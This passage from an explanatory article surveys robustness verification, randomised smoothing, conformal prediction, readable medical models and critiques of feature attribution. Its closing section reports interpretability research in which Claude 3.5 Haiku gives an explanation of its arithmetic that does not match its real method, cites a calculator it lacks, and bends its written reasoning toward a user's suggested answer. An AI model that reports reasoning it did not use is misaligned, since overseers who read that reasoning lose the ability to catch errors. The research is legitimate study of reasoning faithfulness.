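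loss = (1 − λ) · (loss on the worst image an attack finds) + λ · (worst loss that interval bounds allow)

The true worst-case loss lies between the two, because an attack can miss the worst image and interval arithmetic overestimates the loss. A larger λ makes the network easier to verify but restricts the patterns it can learn, which usually lowers accuracy.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks. All are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small sets of weights at every position in the image. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes. For each network, the verifier α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

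| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

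Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which the verifier proved local robustness. The first network labeled 8,354 images correctly, and the verifier certified 6,604 of them. The verifier timed out on at most 658 of the remaining 1,750. For each of the other 1,092 or more, it found an altered version that the network mislabels.

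Because of the timeouts, certified accuracy is only a lower limit on how robust a network is. The first network is robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of the test images, and its wider version on between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wider network may well be the more robust of the two, even though its certified accuracy is lower. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts timed out, and these used about 35 days of computing time.

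Training networks to be certifiably robust greatly reduces their accuracy. Ordinary training now gives well over 95% on CIFAR-10, but networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, correctly label little more than half of the unaltered images and have certificates for about a third. The 41% on TinyImageNet is far above the 0.5% that guessing would give, but it is too low for a car to rely on. These percentages also describe a test set, so they don't certify the particular image a car's camera captures. Certifying that image would require running the verifier on it, which could take many minutes even for an image of only 32 by 32 pixels.

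### Transformers and language models

Most of today's leading language models, and many image classifiers, are transformers. A transformer cuts an image into patches or a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses attention to mix information between them. For a given token, an attention head computes a score for each token j, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average:

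sⱼ = query · keyⱼ

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output = a₁ · value₁ + … + aₙ · valueₙ

The head computes the query from the given token and the keys and values from all the tokens, so a change to the input can alter the query, keys and values at once.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the difficulty comes from multiplying the query by the keys, not from the exponentials. For example, suppose the query and key are single numbers, q and k, each between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 when both are 1 or both are −1, so a linear upper bound must be at least 1 at both points. It must then also be at least 1 halfway between them, where q, k and their product are all 0. If q is fixed, the product is linear in k and the bound is exact.

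Ataei shows that finding the worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens, if the query varies and each token can move within a box. If the query stays fixed, or if each token can only be replaced from a given list, the worst case can be found exactly and efficiently. On GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 blocks of 12 heads each, Ataei's bounds were tighter than those of linear bound propagation for every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Each bound applies to one head and the normalised tokens it receives, not to the model's final answer.

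Verifiers can therefore handle only small complete transformers. The two vision transformers at VNN-COMP 2026 have two and three layers, with three attention heads per layer and 68,000 to 76,000 adjustable numbers. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed these networks, and they reduced the number of layers and heads and replaced the usual normalisation step to make verification feasible. The property to be verified is local robustness at ε = 1/255 on CIFAR-10, where the networks label about 60% and 62% of the unaltered images correctly. The synthetic experiments in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) use a two-layer transformer with only 1,218 adjustable numbers. GPT-2 small has 124 million, more than 1,600 times as many as the larger vision transformer, and current language models are much larger still.

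Text adds another difficulty because words do not change by small amounts. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a sound verifier that can only run the model and look at its outputs may have to try every text up to the chosen length. Even if words are replaced only by synonyms, a 20-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has 5²⁰ versions, almost 100 trillion. Because the number grows so fast, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does not list the combinations one by one.

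Verifiers therefore work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. They enclose the embeddings of the original and its variants in a continuous region and bound the model's output over all of it. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), for example, uses a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides that a computer can store compactly and track efficiently through the layers. A proof holds for every variant in the region, but most points in the region correspond to no text, and an attempted proof can fail because of them.

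One VNN-COMP benchmark shows how modest a provable property about language can be. A language model turns a question such as "are you a robot?" into 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters decides whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The verifier has to prove that this small network gives the answer "yes" for every point in a box around the known paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the 30 numbers, or any new paraphrase that falls outside the box.

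Ladner and Althoff verify GPT-2 one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. They study simpler networks that researchers train as readable stand-ins for parts of a model, and they bound how far a stand-in's output can differ from the original's when words are replaced with synonyms. For each layer, they built a separate region from the values that altered sentences produced there. For one type of stand-in, the proven bound is below 1 in every coordinate in the first layer, but it grows in later layers, arguably until the stand-in is no longer a meaningful interpretation. GPT-2 is also fragile, since 21% of paraphrases that replace one word with a synonym change its next-token prediction. Some of those changes may be reasonable, but each one rules out a proof that the prediction stays the same.

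*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model, replacing the GPT-2 mechanism that handles quotation marks with a small symbolic program. The researchers verified the resulting circuit on 1,280 prompts, and they state that this does not verify the unmodified GPT-2. None of these properties concerns whether an answer is true or whether the model should have refused a request.

### Randomised smoothing

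All these verifiers have to trace bounds through a network, which becomes harder as the network grows. Randomised smoothing only requires running the network. We add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ independently to each input value of the image, record the network's label, repeat this many times and return the most common label. The network together with this voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the original network.

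Let pA be the probability that the network returns the most common label under noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every image closer than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

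The formula comes from the worst network that is consistent with the two probabilities. In that network, a flat boundary separates the images with the top label from the rest. If we move the original image a distance d straight towards the boundary, the top label's probability falls from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below z. At d = 0.3 it is about 0.75. At d = 0.64 it reaches 0.5, and the runner-up is equally probable. For any other network with the same starting probabilities, the top label's probability is at least this high at each distance.

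The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so it isn't directly comparable with ε in the table above. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a distance of 0.43, which is within the radius of 0.64, but changing them all by 8/255 gives 1.74, which is outside it. In an image with 150,528 values, changing each value by only 1/255 gives 1.52. The same radius therefore protects larger images less against small changes spread over the whole image. But a radius of 0.64 also allows a single value to change by 0.64, more than half the brightness range, which no certificate in the table permits.

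Nobody knows pA exactly, so we use a cautious lower limit estimated from repeated runs. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5 and pB taken as 1 − pA, this gives a radius of 1.23. Unanimous results from 100,000 copies would raise the radius only to 1.91. One certificate can take thousands of runs of the network, and about one certificate in a thousand may be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

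More noise doesn't always help either. Doubling σ to 1 would double the radius if pA stayed at 0.9, but noise also hides the object. If pA drops to 0.7 and pB rises to 0.3, the radius falls to 0.52. Engineers usually train the network on noisy images to limit this loss, though doing so somewhat reduces accuracy on clean ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides a limit on the average error over ordinary inputs and does not examine neighbouring images at all. The system returns a set of labels, which contains the right one with a chosen probability. With an error allowance of 10% and 99 labelled images that played no part in training, it works like this:

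1. Give each of the 99 images a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the network did badly.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general this is number (n + 1) × (1 − error allowance), rounded up, for n images.
3. For a new image, compute the score that each label would have if it were correct, and return every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

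If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. Suppose the network gives "pedestrian" 0.55, "cyclist" 0.35 and "signpost" 0.10. The system then returns pedestrian and cyclist, and a car could treat that answer as a reason to slow down.

The proof starts by ranking the new image's true score together with the 99 others. If all 100 images come from the same source in no particular order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10%. A network of any size or quality therefore meets the 90% target, but a poor network's sets are large and less useful.

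The 90% is an average over possible choices of the 99 images and over all types of image. For one particular choice of 99 images, the actual figure is typically within about three percentage points of 90%. With 999 images, it is typically within about one point. Because the figure also averages over image types, the system can do much worse on some types than on others. If 5% of images show pedestrians, it could omit the right label for all of them and for about 5% of the other images, and still reach 90% overall. Engineers can prevent this by computing a separate threshold for each label, which requires enough labelled images of each type. Stricter allowances also require more images. An allowance of 0.1% requires at least 999, and an allowance of one in a billion, the order of magnitude required for aviation's most critical functions, requires almost a billion.

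The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely. If the 99 came from daytime drives and the new one from a night drive, the new score is more likely to be among the largest, and the proof no longer guarantees the 10% limit. A change of place alone can also reduce accuracy considerably. Ladner and colleagues list a traffic-sign network at VNN-COMP 2026 that was trained on German signs. It recognised 96.45% of German test signs, 88.17% of Belgian ones and 81.50% of Chinese ones, although the test included only types of sign that also occur in the German data. A set containing just the network's first choice would have met a 90% target in Germany and missed it in both other countries. The method itself could not have detected the shortfall, because that requires correct labels from the new place.

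Two verifiers in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, also use conformal prediction. NNV's developers report that this method scales better to large networks and inputs than their exact methods, although it gives only probabilistic guarantees. The verifiers use random inputs from the region around an image as calibration cases, and calculate a limit that the network's output will probably stay within for another random input from that region. The limit may not hold for an attacker's input, because attackers don't choose at random. In the cat-and-dog example, random changes moved the sum by about 0.02 and the worst change moved it by 1.2, so even a billion random samples would almost certainly have contained no adversarial example.

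## Pneumonia risk: explaining a network after the fact or using a readable model

A robustness certificate or a conformal prediction set limits how a network can fail, but neither explains the network's answer. In the mid-1990s, medical researchers decided not to use their most accurate model on patients because they could not see what it had learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case and fits a readable model to the same data.

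The original project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best as measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset the networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features. On the other dataset, the one in the 2015 paper, the networks led by only about 0.02.

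A less accurate program in the same project produced readable rules. According to one of them, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

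Test accuracy could not expose the problem, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care. The hospital needed to know how patients would fare without the care they got, but the data only showed how they fared with it. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have dealt with asthma, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they did not know what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma but had a single asthma weight that they could change by hand.

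### A model made of graphs

The 2015 dataset describes 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Each patient has 46 features, such as age, heart rate, blood tests and findings from a chest X-ray. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their model is a generalised additive model with a few pairwise terms:

risk score = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + (terms for 10 pairs of features)

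probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−risk score))

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, so a doctor can look at it as a graph. The function for a pair of features can be shown as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

The age term is an example of how to read such a model. Its curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The constant b is a score of −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of roughly 10%. If a patient's other terms sum to zero, the predicted risk is therefore about 8% at age 40 and 14% at age 86.

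| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The 1990s network isn't in this comparison, but it beat logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put it at roughly 0.86, about the same as the additive model. The test set contains only about 470 deaths, so each pneumonia figure has a standard error of around 0.01. Testing all models on the same patients removes some of that noise, but the ranking of models with very close scores still means little.

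Like the earlier models, the additive model learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time anyone could see it because asthma has its own graph. An expert can delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk score. Since every graph averages to zero over the training patients, deleting one does not bias the predictions made from the others.

The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these histories, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Staff had apparently entered every rate between 40 and 120 as "normal", which the dataset stores as zero.

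All of this depended on medical knowledge. The asthma graph is alarming only to a reader who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The age graph has a small jump at 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether it came from how doctors treat very old patients or from the fitting procedure.

### Explaining the network afterwards

The alternative is to keep the network and apply a separate explanation method to it. Three of the best-known methods give every feature a score for one particular prediction. Two small functions, each with two inputs that are either 0 or 1, help show what the scores mean. "x₁ and x₂" outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and "x₁ or x₂" outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Both functions output 1 for the input (1, 1), but the first needs both inputs to be 1, while the second needs only one.

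Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly. The program calculates these slopes as it does in training, but for the inputs instead of the weights. For an image, it displays the size of each pixel's slope as a heat map.

Slopes make less sense for yes/no features. The network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂" correctly for all four inputs, and at (1, 1) its slope is 1 for each feature. The network ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) gives the same four outputs, but its slopes at (1, 1) are 2 and 1. Saliency therefore makes the two features equally important in the first network and x₁ twice as important as x₂ in the second, although both networks give the same output for every possible patient. They differ only on inputs that no patient can have, such as a value of 0.9 for asthma.

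LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input:

1. Make many altered copies of the patient's record.
2. Run the network on each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the network's answers, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

The result depends heavily on the third step. If all four inputs count equally, LIME gives each feature a coefficient of 1/2 for both "x₁ and x₂" and "x₁ or x₂", so it cannot distinguish them. If each changed feature divides a copy's weight by three, the coefficients become 3/4 for "and" and 1/4 for "or". Neither choice of weights is uniquely correct.

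SHAP, from 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are features. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the network's average output when the features in S keep this patient's values and the others vary at random. If both inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the averages at (1, 1) are:

| Features kept at 1 | v for "x₁ and x₂" | v for "x₁ or x₂" |
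|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| x₁ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

We now add the features one at a time and record how much each raises the average. For "x₁ and x₂", x₁ adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second. Its score is the mean over both orders, 3/8. For "x₁ or x₂", it adds 1/4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 1/8. By symmetry, x₂ gets the same scores. The two scores add up to the gap between the output and its average, which is 3/4 in one case and 1/4 in the other. For n features the general formula is

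score of feature i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S. With 46 features there are 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, such sets to evaluate, so the SHAP tool estimates the scores.

These methods might well have exposed the asthma pattern. If asthma lowered the 1990s network's risk estimate in most records, all three would probably have given asthma a negative score, and a doctor would have noticed. For an additive model with only single-feature terms, SHAP returns the height of each graph relative to that graph's average. But the researchers worried about the patterns they had not thought of, and they would have needed reliable scores to find those in a network.

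### Tests of the scores

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys the network's ability to classify, so an explanation of what it had learned should change too. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from a popular variant called guided backpropagation hardly changed when the higher layers became random, and still outlined the object neatly. The researchers also compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels with maps from normally trained networks. A method that fails such checks cannot be explaining the classification, however convincing its maps look, and passing them is only a minimum requirement.

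*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general result on whether users can infer from SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores what happens when a feature changes. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes of the model's output along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Both methods are "complete", which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over reference cases. They are also "linear", which means that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

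The problem arises even with one feature. Suppose a model that predicts risk from body temperature alone gives 15% for a patient at 39°C and averages 10% over the reference patients. Completeness requires the patient's temperature score to be +5 percentage points. The score is the same whether predicted risk rises or falls between 39°C and 40°C, as long as the predictions at other temperatures keep the average at 10%. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that predicted risk rises with temperature.

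Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for every pair of local behaviours a user might want to tell apart. Whatever rule the user applies to the scores, its worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which is what a coin flip achieves. The theorem has conditions:

- The feature varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values.
- Some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is interested in.
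- The class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest nearby with suitable straight-line pieces further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, and linear models do not.

Temperature and age therefore fall under the theorem, but a yes/no feature like asthma does not. The theorem also concerns the worst case over all models in the class, and training might produce better-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether each method could find the direction in which to change a feature and identify the features to which the output is sensitive. They got the true answers by changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was near chance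 on images.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. For asthma, we could easily switch the entry in each of the 14,199 records, run the network again and see whether the predicted risk falls. We could do the same for all 46 features and all 1,035 pairs of features. This would be a good check on any network, but it would cover only the changes we try, whereas we can see every term in the additive model.

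### When the decisive feature scores zero

Joao Marques-Silva and his co-authors have raised a different objection, which also applies to yes/no features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two such features, x₁ and x₂. When x₁ = 1, the output is always 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the output.

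With uniform inputs, the average output is 3/4. It is 1 when we keep only x₁, 5/4 when we keep only x₂, and 1 when we keep both. So x₁ adds 1/4 if it comes first and −1/4 if it comes second, which average to a SHAP score of 0. The score of x₂ is 1/4. A user who ranks features by score would conclude that only x₂ matters. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals occur for yes/no functions with any number of inputs, and *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports them in experiments with exact Shapley values and with the SHAP tool.

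One reply is that SHAP scores and relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) discusses this reply and finds no meaning the scores could have that would not mislead a decision-maker. It also quotes earlier work that justified Shapley values by claiming that a feature without influence gets a score of zero. The paper's answer seems too strong, because x₂ in the example does influence the function when x₁ = 0, and its score correctly describes its share of the gap between this output and the average. But people often want to know what could change this patient's prediction, and for that question the score is misleading.

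The critics have since proposed a repair. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the trouble entirely to the choice of v, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps the Shapley formula but sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ now scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. However, the new scores do not distinguish "x₁ and x₂" from "x₁ or x₂" at (1, 1), since both features get 1/2 in each case.

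Correlated features make any feature ranking harder to interpret. If wheezing and asthma usually occur together, one model may rely on wheezing and an equally accurate model on asthma. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that under such conditions no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete. The argument applies to any type of model, including readable ones. Deleting the asthma graph from a readable model may leave part of asthma's effect in the graphs for wheezing and chronic lung disease.

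### Feature values that fix the output

A formal explanation gives a set of features instead of scores. If these features keep their present values, the output is guaranteed to stay the same whatever values the other features take. Researchers call the set an abductive explanation if removing any feature would break this guarantee. For "x₁ and x₂" at (1, 1), the only such set is {x₁, x₂}. For "x₁ or x₂" at the same point, there are two, {x₁} and {x₂}. The sets therefore show that the first function needs both inputs to be 1 for this output, while the second needs only one of them.

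Such a set could have proved that the pneumonia network had the asthma problem. Suppose the network classifies a patient as low-risk, and "asthma = yes" belongs to an abductive explanation. Since asthma is not superfluous, the network classifies some record that matches all the other values in the set as high-risk. That record must have "asthma = no", or it would match the whole set. If we change only its asthma entry to "yes", the network must classify it as low-risk. So adding asthma changes the classification of at least one possible record from high-risk to low-risk. The record might be medically absurd, because the guarantee covers all combinations of values, including ones that no patient has.

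The usual way to find an abductive explanation is to start with all features fixed and try to free them one by one. For "x₁ or x₂" at (1, 1), we can free x₁, because x₂ = 1 still guarantees the output. We cannot then free x₂, because (0, 0) gives a different output. This leaves {x₂}. Trying to free x₂ first would have left {x₁}.

In a network, each of these steps requires a proof that covers every combination of values the free features can take, so it needs a verifier like those for ACAS Xu. An image with 784 pixels can require 784 proofs, and each may take exponentially long. Finding the smallest possible set is even harder because the order of the steps matters. For images, researchers usually let the free pixels change only by a small ε, as in a robustness certificate. The fixed pixels are then sufficient only against small changes to the free ones.

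*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by using linear bounds to free many pixels at once. For a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, the method and a final exact step took 34 seconds per image and left an average of 114 of the 784 pixels in the explanation. An earlier tool, VeriX+, took 57 seconds and left 160. Boumazouza and colleagues also report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network, a deeper design, on CIFAR-10 photographs.

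The largest network explained in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) has about 230,000 ReLU neurons and 17.2 million parameters. On three test images from each dataset, a standard explanation took an average of four hours for handwritten digits and seven hours for CIFAR-10. For the digits, it contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier had not shown that any of these pixels mattered, and they were included only because it ran out of time.

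De Palma and colleagues therefore separate pixels proven to matter from those on which the verifier times out. This reduced the time to between one and two hours and identified 207 pixels per digit that can change the answer, with 249 undecided. The explanation still includes more than half of the image, which is a lot for a person to interpret. A network with 46 inputs and the small size typical of the 1990s would be a far easier case.

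Additive models are easier still. Without interactions between features, the number of verifier calls needed to find the smallest set grows only in proportion to the number of features. Earlier work showed this, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) builds on it. Suppose, for example, that a patient's score is 1.0 above the threshold for "high-risk", and freeing each of four features could lower it by at most 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. If we free the features with the smallest effects first, the first three together lower the score by at most 0.9. The patient therefore stays high-risk, and the smallest explanation is the fourth feature alone.

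This calculation no longer works when features interact, because two features can have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Refaeli and colleagues prove that interactions make the problem as hard as it is for networks in general, even if every term involves only a limited number of features. The problem becomes manageable if the interactions are sparse and overlap little, or if we accept a stricter definition of "sufficient" that can give larger sets.

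### Readable models or tested accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of this kind. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation simpler than the network must sometimes give a different result, since otherwise it could replace the network. If it agrees with the network for 90% of patients, it is wrong about what the network does for the other 10%. She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, and proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model where a readable one performs as well.

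Her first argument applies to simple stand-ins such as LIME's weighted sum, but not to abductive explanations, which make a limited but proven claim about a network. Abductive explanations, however, may be too large to be useful or take too long to compute.

The philosopher Alex John London defends the opposite priority in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. Medicine has also adopted harmful treatments because the theory behind them sounded convincing. London concludes that careful testing of a system's accuracy for a specific purpose can justify its use, even if nobody can explain its answers.

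In the pneumonia case, the networks were accurate on patients who had received the usual care, but the hospital would have used the predictions to change that care. Testing that use would require measuring what happens to patients when doctors follow the predictions, and some asthmatic patients might have died during the test. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to alter treatment just to obtain unbiased data. London's argument is therefore strongest where researchers can safely test the actual use, as with software that reads an X-ray alongside a doctor. Where they can't, as here, reading the model is one of the few ways to find such errors before they harm patients.

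The evidence on accuracy partly supports Rudin. On both hospital problems, the additive model with pairwise interactions was about as accurate as the best opaque method tested. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract about the same work, describes the model as matching the best of the old pneumonia networks. The method's developers produced these results, using tables in which every column already means something to a doctor. On nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues found that models with interactions were significantly more accurate than purely additive ones, so restricting a model to single features can reduce its accuracy.

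Readable models also become harder to read as they grow. The readmission model uses 3,956 features and has 4,456 terms, far more graphs than any doctor will inspect. Caruana and colleagues sort the terms by their effect on one patient and examine the top six. This explains individual predictions well, but a dangerous term that affects few patients could go unnoticed among thousands of others.

Adding up one curve per pixel would not work for photographs, because a dark pixel can belong to a pedestrian, a tyre or a shadow, depending on the pixels around it. A readable model of images needs meaningful features as its inputs. In concept bottleneck models, a network predicts named concepts such as "red light", and a simpler model uses them to make the decision.

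## Language models: whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Unlike a pneumonia network, a language model can answer questions about how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Asked how it got there, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught at school. The researchers found that the model had computed the sum in a different way.

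Two paths ran in parallel inside the model. One added approximate sizes to get a total of about 92. The other used only the last digits to determine that the total ends in 5, as it always does when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

Both methods give the same answer, so no one could tell from the answer alone that the explanation was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, but it learned to add through many small changes to its weights, and nothing required its explanations to match its method.

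### Tracing a sum through the model

In a transformer, attention layers alternate with layers of ordinary neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its value is hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore built a replacement model. They kept the attention layers and trained a new set of units, called features, to reproduce the output of the neuron layers. The training loss had two parts:

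loss = (error in reproducing the neuron layers' output) + λ · (penalty for active features)

The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given token. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average. People can often work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it. For addition, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

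The next step was an attribution graph, which shows how features contributed to one another and to the answer for a single prompt. As with ordinary neurons, each contribution is a value times a weight, and the contributions add up. To make this work across attention layers, the researchers hold the attention weights at their values for that prompt, so the graph shows what information attention moved from one token to another but not why attention moved it. They also add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original.

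The replacement could still reach the same answer by a different route from the original, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in the original model. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 but kept the approximate size. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The experiments support a separate path for last digits, but they don't give an exact rule for how disturbing that path changes the answer.

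The feature for 6 and 9 also affected predictions outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

These graphs account for only part of what a model does, by the researchers' own figures. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer model the error was about 11.5%, but the replacement, running on its own, predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which left out tokens that the original predicted easily. In one representative graph, Ameisen and colleagues traced about 61% of the influence on the output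 through features back to the prompt. The rest came from the corrections, which nobody can interpret. Cutting a graph down to a readable size typically loses about another fifth of the explanation.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude's account of the sum came after the answer and could not have influenced it. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before the answer, and all the text it has written so far becomes input for the next word. Reasoning models are language models trained to do this at length, often in a separate text before the reply. A reader of that text might notice a mistake or a harmful plan in time to stop it, if the text reflects what determines the answer.

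Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's stated reasoning sometimes matched its real reasoning and sometimes did not. When the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, as in its written steps. The cosine of 23,423 is too hard for the model to compute directly. In one attempt, it referred to a calculator it did not have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation.

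In another attempt, the model had to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from the suggestion. It divided 4 by 5, wrote roughly 0.8 as the cosine, and so arrived at 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model changed its written steps to reach them. In the square-root problem, the model gave the right answer whatever they suggested.

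The researchers chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, so the examples show that unfaithful reasoning exists and that circuit tracing can sometimes expose it, but not how common it is.

### Counting acknowledged hints

To measure how often reasoning is unfaithful, researchers use a test that needs no access to a model's internals:

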